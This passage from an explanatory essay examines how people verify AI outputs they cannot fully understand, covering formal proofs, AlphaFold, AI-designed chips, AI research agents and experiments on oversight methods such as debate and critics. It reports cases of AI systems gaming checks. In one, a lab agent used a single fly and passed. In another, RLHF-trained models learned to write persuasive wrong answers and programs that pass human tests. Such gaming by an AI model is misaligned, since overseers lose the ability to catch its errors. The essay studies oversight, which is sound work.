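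Maynard's reaction to the Riemann proof resembles Thurston's. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis (RH), as Hindustan Times points out, so confirmation alone added little. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told the New York Times. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books and doesn't pretend to be its author.

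A checked proof is enough for anyone who only needs the theorem. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a valid proof removes that assumption from all of them, whether or not anyone can explain it. But mathematicians who hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere need more than a checked proof. Conrad and Calegari seem to disagree mainly about who should do the explaining, and when. Releasing Alpöge's code early will have done little harm if others soon extract the ideas from it, but Conrad's complaint will look stronger if knowing the answer makes people less willing to look for the reasons.

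### Rejecting a proof without understanding it

Someone who runs Lean on a faulty proof can reject it without any of the four grades of understanding, because the kernel finds the invalid step. The kernel can do this because mathematicians can define a valid step exactly and in advance, which nobody can do for a good move in Go.

The check must also withstand AI systems that learn to pass it. The program that researchers trained only to beat KataGo found a flaw that the engine's expert users had missed. Training an AI system to produce proofs that Lean accepts could likewise reward it for exploiting a bug in the kernel or a badly formulated statement. Using several checkers protects against a kernel bug, unless they all share it, but not against a badly formulated statement, because every checker would accept the false twin-prime proof.

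A failed check doesn't show that a theorem is false, or even that the original argument is wrong, since the error may be in the translation into Lean. Anyone who accepted only the formalised results in OpenAI's October release would have set aside 58 per cent of the main results, many of which may be correct.

People still have to check the formal statement for errors, but it is much shorter than the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, using definitions that experts have already vetted. Stating that Yang–Mills theory exists takes far more lines, because the definitions have to capture what physicists mean by a quantum theory. Outside mathematics, there is often no formal statement to check. No proof checker can certify that a drug is safe, for example, so people have to find out by experiment.

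Nobody in these cases measured how well mathematicians spot errors in AI-written proofs, or tested whether they can predict what a system will prove or where it will go wrong. The October manuscripts could be used to test error-spotting. Mathematicians could record their verdicts on results that have no Lean proof yet, and faithful formalisations could later settle many of those results. The test should also include some manuscripts with planted errors, because a missing Lean proof may only mean that nobody has finished writing one.

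## Scientific predictions and designs that are tested by experiment

Scientists can check a predicted protein structure by measuring the real protein, and a new radio chip design by building the chip and testing it. A proof checker can't verify either one. An experiment can expose an error that nobody foresaw, even in a design that nobody understands. But experiments take time and money, and people often turn to AI systems to avoid that expense. Those who skip the experiment have to rely on the system's own estimate of its accuracy or on an expert's judgment.

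### AlphaFold's confidence score

A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and the chain usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts that shape from the order of the residues. It also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT.

The score estimates how well the prediction would match an experimental structure around that residue. Once there is an experimental structure, anyone can calculate the match directly. They measure the distance from the residue to every other residue within 15 ångströms of it. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) They then measure the same distances in the prediction and find the share that are off by less than 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The result is the average of the four shares. If a residue has 20 neighbours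 and 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the distances are within the four limits, the shares are 60, 80, 90 and 100 per cent, and the result is 82.5.

AlphaFold's network learned to estimate this number from proteins whose structures were already known. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence. Scores below 50 often belong to parts of the chain that have no fixed shape.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with maps that crystallographers calculate from how protein crystals scatter X-rays. Many predictions matched the maps closely, and errors were much more common where AlphaFold's confidence score was low. But some predictions with very high scores were also wrong. In some, the whole protein was distorted or two of its parts were at the wrong angle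 to each other, while in others the errors were local. About 10 per cent of the residues scoring above 90 were off by more than 2 ångströms, which can be enough to mislead someone designing a drug to fit the protein.

At that rate, a protein with 300 residues, all scoring above 90, would have about 30 in the wrong place on average, and the scores would be little help in finding them. The errors would probably cluster, so many proteins would have almost none and a few would have a lot.

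One reason for confident errors is that AlphaFold 2 doesn't account for the metal ions, drugs and other molecules that can change a protein's shape. Another is that pLDDT mostly reflects distances between nearby residues, so two halves of a protein can each score 95 while the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate for that kind of error, which users have to remember to check.

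AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include many of these other molecules. It builds a structure by gradually removing noise from random atom positions. This sometimes produces spirals where the real chain has no fixed shape, though they usually have low confidence scores. The 10 per cent figure comes from AlphaFold 2, so it may be too high or too low for AlphaFold 3.

### Trusting the score or spotting the error

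A biologist who ignores every region that AlphaFold scores below 70 will avoid many errors without spotting them, because the biologist is relying on the score instead of judging the structure. The score is AlphaFold's estimate of its own accuracy, so the rule is only as good as that estimate and can't catch an error in a region that scores highly. KataGo's users had a similar problem when the engine put its winning chances above 99 per cent in games it was about to lose.

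AlphaFold's score deserves more trust than that comparison suggests, since researchers have checked it against many experimental structures. Their checks establish how often high-scoring regions are wrong, but to spot an error in a particular one, a biologist needs some other reason to doubt it, such as knowing that the protein holds a zinc ion where the prediction leaves no room for one.

It would be fairly easy to test whether biologists can spot errors in high-scoring predictions. Researchers could show them high-scoring regions, some right and some wrong, from proteins whose experimental structures were not yet public, then count the errors they caught and the correct regions they wrongly flagged. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data but didn't test whether people could spot the errors.

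### Correcting a prediction with data

Crystallographers also use AlphaFold's predictions to complete their experiments. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, meaning where the wave is in its cycle. Crystallographers need the phases to calculate a map of the protein. One way to get approximate phases is to calculate them from a model that resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as such models even where every model based on known structures had failed. The two main software packages for crystallography now convert AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, into an estimate of how uncertain each atom's position is.

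The data can then reveal mistakes in the prediction. According to *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* (2024), crystallographers can cut a prediction into parts, fit them to the data, use validation tools to find problem areas, and repair those areas by hand. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (2023) describes a tool that automates much of this by alternating between prediction and rebuilding the model to fit the data.

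This is correction in the full sense, and people can do it without knowing why AlphaFold made the mistake. But the check is not completely independent of the prediction, because phases borrowed from a wrong model can make the map look more like that model. Crystallographers guard against this by leaving a small share of their measurements out of the fitting and testing the finished model on them. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, argue that the field still needs experiments despite AlphaFold's success.

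### Radio chips that nobody can explain

A predicted protein structure has to match the protein's real structure. A chip designer only needs a layout that works, and many different layouts may work.

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) explains that engineers usually start from a familiar arrangement of parts and adjust it. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton starts from what the circuit has to do and works backwards to a design, according to Princeton University (2025).

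The method treats part of the chip as a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas* (Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, 2024) uses such a grid because it can form an antenna of almost any shape. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. For each pattern, the designers want to know how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at another, and how much bounces back, at every frequency of interest. An accurate simulation can calculate this, but it's far too slow to run on millions of patterns. So the designers train a neural network on simulated examples to estimate the answer quickly, and a search program uses the estimates to find promising patterns. They can then simulate the best candidates accurately, build a chip and measure it.

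Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises an IEEE Spectrum article in which Sengupta compares one amplifier's strange-looking layout to a QR code. He reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The designers chose the performance comparisons themselves, but other engineers could repeat the measurements on the same chips without understanding the layouts.

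Sengupta doesn't think anyone understands these chips. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," he told SciTechDaily. If he's right, engineers who use the chips know that they work but can't say why, so they lack even appreciation. But his remark is an expert's impression, and a swap test would be easy to run. Engineers would see pairs of similar layouts, one that works and one that doesn't, and explain the difference.

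*K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026), a study of a related design method at Oregon State and Yale, reports that adding a single square of metal to one layout substantially changed how much of the signal got through. A neural network trained on examples tends to smooth over such sudden changes. Searching for layouts that the network rates highly can make the problem worse, because the search will also find layouts that the network overrates. These layouts fail when engineers simulate them accurately. The program that learned to beat KataGo found the engine's mistakes in much the same way, although it was designed to find them.

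Saha and colleagues use the accurate simulator during the search as well as at the end. Their program develops a batch of layouts in stages. At some stages it simulates the whole batch, estimates which changes in layout go with which changes in the signal, and shifts every layout towards the target. With 16 layouts and five such stages, this would take 80 simulations, plus 16 at the end to choose the best layout. They also point out that very different layouts can produce nearly the same signal. An engineer who fails to predict the program's layout may therefore understand the problem well but have a different solution in mind.

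Sengupta says that AI still produces faulty arrangements, sometimes with hallucinated elements, and that human designers have to correct them. This is compatible with his remark about understanding, because an engineer may notice that a part has no power supply without knowing why the rest of the layout works. Sengupta doesn't say how many faults designers catch by eye and how many they find only in simulation. Measuring the finished chip can also miss faults. A chip that passes every test at room temperature may still fail when it's hot, so someone has to think of testing it at high temperatures.

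### Two research papers by AI agents

An AI system can run its own experiments, but somebody still has to decide whether they answer the research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, then asked the original authors to review the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built to analyse tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

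The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. They searched the literature, fixed faults in their computing setup and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as a software bug and a deadline extension. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

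David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". He thought the choices behind the results had been made after the fact, and that the hedged writing often hid what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the other paper, called its main inference "a huge leap". The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could.

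Nguyen's objection is a good example of error-spotting because it identifies the faulty step and explains what is wrong with it. But both reviewers had spent months on the same questions and were judging work worse than their own, so their reviews don't show whether they could find the flaw in a paper better than anything they could write. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Since both papers were bad, the reviews also don't show how often these reviewers would reject a good one.

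Before they finished, the agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims, when they needed better data or a fresh start. They had money left to try, since both spent less than half of the $3,000. In terms of the four steps of correction, the reviewers noticed and located the faults, but the agents failed to choose a better alternative.

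Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted the results. These two rejections are evidence only about agents of mid-2026, and the team plans to test newer models.

In the same study, twelve collaborators who study AI agents for a living forecast how the agents would do before seeing any results. They hadn't seen the research questions either, which made forecasting harder. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Seven of eleven expected cherry-picked results,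 but the team searched the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make a stronger case.

### The right answer from one fly

Reviewers mainly see a paper's finished product, which can be right even when the work behind it is wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how this happened in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine analyses.

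One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

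Suppose three flies move at 10, 20 and 30 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 20, which is also the second fly's speed. If the third fly moves at 60 instead, the average rises to 30, but an agent that looks only at the second fly still reports 20.

Passi and Singh call this kind of review auditing, and it takes a lot of reading. In one test they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour. Asking an agent to summarize its reasoning is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such summaries are often incomplete or wrong.

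People can also monitor an agent while it works, if they know what to look for. In another task, the agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher first plotted both their positions. If the lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong. But the plot can still look fine when there is a subtler error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame.

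The third option, steering, means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory tried short prompts, which stated the goal and supplied the data, and long ones, which added intermediate steps and useful code. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, while the long one cost more to run. An instruction to average every fly separately would presumably have prevented the shortcut, but a researcher would have had to think of it first, so steering depends on predicting where the agent will go wrong. Writing out every step also requires the researcher to do much of the work that the agent was meant to save.

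These are individual cases, and Passi and Singh don't report how many errors the laboratory caught or missed. The laboratory's scientists knew how to do the analyses themselves. In the fly task, they also had a correct answer to compare with, but they still believed at first that the agent had succeeded.

### How much each check costs

The table gives typical delays. Those for proteins and chips are rough, because they vary a great deal from one project to the next.

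| Output | Check | Typical delay | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Confidence score | None | Confident mistakes |
| Protein structure | X-ray experiment | Weeks to years | Shapes the protein takes in other conditions |
| Chip layout | Accurate simulation | Minutes to hours | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Chip layout | Building and measuring | Months | Failures in conditions nobody tests |
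| Research paper | Review by experts on the question | Days | Faults beyond the reviewer's knowledge |
| Data analysis | Reading the agent's records | Minutes to days | Small slips in a long record |

It makes sense to run quick checks first and save slower ones for whatever passes, but some errors will pass because the quick checks can't detect them. A biologist who runs experiments only on low-scoring regions will never find the errors in high-scoring ones, and a designer who never runs an accurate simulation won't find the layouts that the neural network overrates. Both should also test a few outputs that look fine, preferably picked at random.

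Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 predictions with high scores and can test only 20 of them. If all 20 are right, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 14 per cent of the 1,000 are wrong. That may be good enough for choosing which proteins to study next. But up to about 140 predictions could still be wrong, and the laboratory wouldn't know which ones.

The delay before a test also matters, because other people may build on a wrong prediction for years, and by then the original error may be hard to trace. A chip fault found after manufacture costs far more than one found in simulation.

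### When no experiment is affordable or safe

Some proposals can be fully tested only by carrying them out. An AI system might suggest releasing genetically altered mosquitoes whose new gene spreads through the wild population, or cooling the planet by adding particles to the upper atmosphere. If the proposal is wrong, a full test may cause a disaster.

People can still test parts of such a proposal in stages, starting with mosquitoes in a cage, then moving to an isolated island, and stopping if anything unexpected happens. Drug developers do much the same when they try a new compound on cells and animals before giving it to a few volunteers. This approach works for faults that appear on a small scale, but it will miss those that appear only in a large population or after ten years.

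Chip engineers can also simulate a whole design. A simulator is a model, and they trust theirs because they have compared it with thousands of finished chips. Nobody has a comparable record for deliberately cooling a planet. If an AI system searches for the plan that looks best in the simulator, it may find one that looks good because of the simulator's mistakes.

When one failure would be a catastrophe, a good record on similar problems is less reassuring than it seems. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a system's proposals fail, people would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row. That result applies to a new proposal only if it resembles the ones they tested, and a proposal that goes beyond anything people have thought of probably doesn't.

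Without a full test, people have to find the error by examining the proposal, as Nguyen did with the agent's paper. He could because he knew more about the question than the agent did. When a system knows more than any reviewer, the safest choice may be not to carry out its proposal, even though it might have worked.

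## Experiments in which people judge the answers of stronger models

Viet Nguyen found the faulty step in an AI agent's research paper, but one case can't show how often people catch such faults. To measure that, experimenters need many answers they already know to be right or wrong, and judges who don't know which are which. Several teams have run such experiments with language models, mostly on questions about texts, facts and short programs. The models often do better than the judges but rarely beat experts with unlimited time, because somebody has to establish the right answers before the experiment.

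### Training on human approval

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound convincing, the language model can raise its score by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

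Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a long story, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it and write tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

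The researchers then counted how often the judges accepted the model's output on the questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted approval by judges of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted approval by chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
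| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model was hardly more accurate than before. The judges spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. But its arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed all the judges' tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones, while the untrained model's, whose error was easier to find, passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests.

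The reward for programs helps explain this. Judges in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two such tests. Training then favoured programs that passed the kind of check people were likely to make. Searching for chip layouts that a neural network rates highly has a similar effect.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the training may account for much of the result. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the stories averaged about 5,000. In roughly 87 per cent of the examples, the truncated story was too short to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by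 making its answers sound more convincing.

When Chandna and colleagues gave both networks the full story and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. But they reran only one of the experiment's three versions and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The same problem was milder in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as part of a realistic setup but hadn't mentioned it in the paper.

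The criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large, but the judges still accepted many more wrong answers from a model that was no better at the task. How well people spot errors therefore depends on what a system's training rewarded as well as on their own skill, and the share of errors they catch with one model may not hold for the next. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some support from another setup, in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80 per cent and also increased empty rhetoric and unverified claims. But higher ratings don't show how many of those claims people would have caught if they had been looking for errors.

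### A company that doubled its output

People who review AI systems' work for a living may not have time to look at every answer, as judges in an experiment do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

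The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
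| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Even among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 to about 31 per cent, but two common signs of quality changed little. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

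These figures are weak evidence of how well people were catching errors. Reviewers help decide what to merge, so the merge rate stays high if they become more lenient. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them faulty, and its developers find and revert 20 of those. The revert rate is 2 per cent. If the company later merges 2,000 changes a month, 200 of them faulty, and developers find and revert only 40, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, but the number of undetected faulty changes has risen from 30 to 160.

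Nothing suggests that this happened at the company. He and his colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. After the mandate, the AI-written ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging, so people don't seem to have approved them more casually. Authors also weren't especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their measures could miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

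Review of AI-written code is also patchy in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' public code and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests made without AI. The rate for AI-made pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. These studies measure how often people had a chance to spot errors, which limits how many they could have caught.

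### Explanations and wrong advice

A good explanation should help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, correct or not.

In a study published the same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model, and showed some of them exactly how the model calculated its figure. When the calculation used only a few features of the apartment, people who saw it were better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too many numbers to take in.

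More recent work has looked for the part of an explanation that makes people's judgments worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check single sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, chosen quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to different groups of about 72 people and compared them with a group that had no help. They focused on 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about.

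Without help, people correctly judged 71.3 per cent of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly and 61.5 per cent of those it had got wrong. People who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong. The help therefore produced no clear gain overall.

People who saw only the search results and the quotations did better. Their accuracy was 79.3 per cent where the assistant was right and 64.0 per cent where it was wrong. The second figure is too close to 61.5 per cent to count as an improvement. The evidence therefore let people use the assistant's good work without being misled by its errors, but it didn't make them better at rejecting those errors.

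When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, practice had raised the average unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer helped, and seeing the assistant's verdict and confidence as well now made people less accurate than having no help.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues also used the assistant itself as a rater. It was right on 87.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the assistant 60.5 per cent. (This 71.3 comes from a majority vote in an earlier round and matches the figure above by coincidence.) So the researchers used the assistant's verdict where it was confident and the people's verdict on the other 280.

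This raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when the people could see the evidence. The researchers chose the cut-off between confident and doubtful partly because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. Still, people improved the results of a system that was more accurate than they were on average.

They could do so only for sentences in which the assistant had low confidence. Of its roughly 236 errors, about 111 were in those sentences. The other 125 or so were in sentences where it had high confidence, which this arrangement never sends to a person.

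### Help that reduces corrections

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included deciding whether a model was lying, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a factual claim was true. The researchers had picked tasks that are hard for models, and people and AI did about equally well on them. A vote of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3 per cent.

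The people and the models often failed on different questions. On 12.7 per cent of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have answered 78 per cent correctly. The correlation between the people's errors and the models' was about 0.4, compared with 0.6 between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's. A human reviewer may therefore catch errors that a second model would share with the first.

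The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

| Kind of help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
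| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Seeing Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistakes they made. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, people without help answered about 500 correctly, while people who saw its suggestions answered only about 280 correctly. The second group made up for most of this loss by doing better on questions Sonnet got right, but an overseer adds nothing by agreeing with a system when it is right. On one set of unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with the first kind of help and to 84.9 per cent with the second.

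Offering alternatives didn't encourage people to choose something other than Sonnet's first choice, even though they couldn't see which answer that was. In one of the lie-detection tasks, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. The version of Sonnet that helped people couldn't search the web, which may partly explain why its help lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points.

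Shi and colleagues warn that their group comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences. They then tried to combine the human and AI answers by choosing whichever seemed more reliable, as Jain and colleagues had done. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, the best method for each did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better of the two sources alone. The approach had worked for one fact-checking assistant with a good measure of its own confidence, but these results suggest that it doesn't work everywhere.

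### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation that doesn't help people catch errors might still help them predict a model's answers to changed questions. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped people make such predictions when the model was summarising news, but left much room for improvement when it was giving medical suggestions. They suspect that this way of testing explanations suits tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge.

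*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested newer models. Five language models, from a small one to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, served as predictors, and two models of very different sizes provided explanations. The explanations didn't make any of the predictors more accurate. The researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. This helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, many of which were wrong. Mayne and colleagues (2026) did find that explanations helped, perhaps because they used different tasks.

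The predictors in this experiment were all AI models, so people might do better or worse, but a person who believed the confident claims would be misled in the same way. The results count against using explanations to predict a model's behaviour, but not against using them to learn about the subject, because an explanation that is useless for predicting the model can still give a good reason for the answer.

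### AI critics

People can ask a second model, called a critic, to find faults in a model's answer instead of asking the first model to explain it. If the first model writes a program, for example, the critic lists possible faults and where each one is. A person then checks the listed faults and decides whether to accept the program, reject it or have it repaired. Jan Leike had this arrangement in mind for checking code.

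The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024. According to Jain and colleagues, it was better at spotting errors than individual people, but a person working with it could not do better than it did alone. The critic is still useful to someone who would otherwise have none.

Critics also face a trade-off between finding more real faults and inventing fewer. Suppose a program has four bugs. A cautious critic might report two of them and one imaginary bug, while a thorough critic might report three real bugs and six imaginary ones. The thorough critic lets the person catch one more bug, but they have to check nine reports instead of three. If they get tired and dismiss a third of the nine without looking, they will confirm only two real bugs on average, the same number as if they had checked all three of the cautious critic's reports. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues'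 study had much the same problem because they made many minor complaints.

### Debate

In a debate, a researcher gives two copies of a strong model the same question and assigns each a different answer to defend, whether or not it is true. The copies argue for a fixed number of rounds and can attack each other's claims. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. In training, the winner would get the reward. Researchers hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, so that the honest side tends to win and models learn to be honest.

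The usual comparison is with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it gets only half the questions right. The Deception Chess games mixed the two arrangements.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount the mixed results of early experiments. In 2022, short debates about a story didn't help judges. In 2023, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and helped more when the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive. But Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no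 private text, judges often did just as well by answering the question themselves.

A debater can quote the sentence in the hidden text that proves its opponent wrong. The judge can understand that sentence even though they couldn't have found it themselves. This is close to Paul Christiano's informed oversight. Experiments with hidden text don't show what happens when a system is ahead of the judge because it reasons better, and has no single sentence to quote.

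Two later experiments used real people with their own opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent after a debate but fell by 1.3 per cent after consulting a single adviser. AI judges that imitated people with various beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

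Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. After a debate, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

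The debates corrected many false beliefs, but the experiment doesn't establish that people who had read one did better than guessing, which with two options would be right 50 per cent of the time. The percentages match 38 of 92 people choosing correctly before reading a debate and 53 afterwards, and 53 out of 92 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47 to 68 per cent. The researchers also asked some participants about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose there too, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that rise could easily be chance.

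Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when several people judged the same debate and the votes of the more confident counted for more. With AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that drop may have been chance.

A debate can also have little effect on people's accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, one group saw two opposing explanations side by side, which amounts to a single-round debate. This group did no better than people without help when the assistant was right, and no worse when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the group may have ignored both explanations.

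### A flaw that neither side can find

Even a good debater may be unable to expose a false argument if it is long enough. One proposal is to debate long arguments in pieces. Debater A splits the question into smaller claims and says that all of them are true. Debater B picks the claim that is false, and A has to split that claim in turn. They continue until they disagree about a claim small enough for the judge to check directly, without having to read the whole argument.

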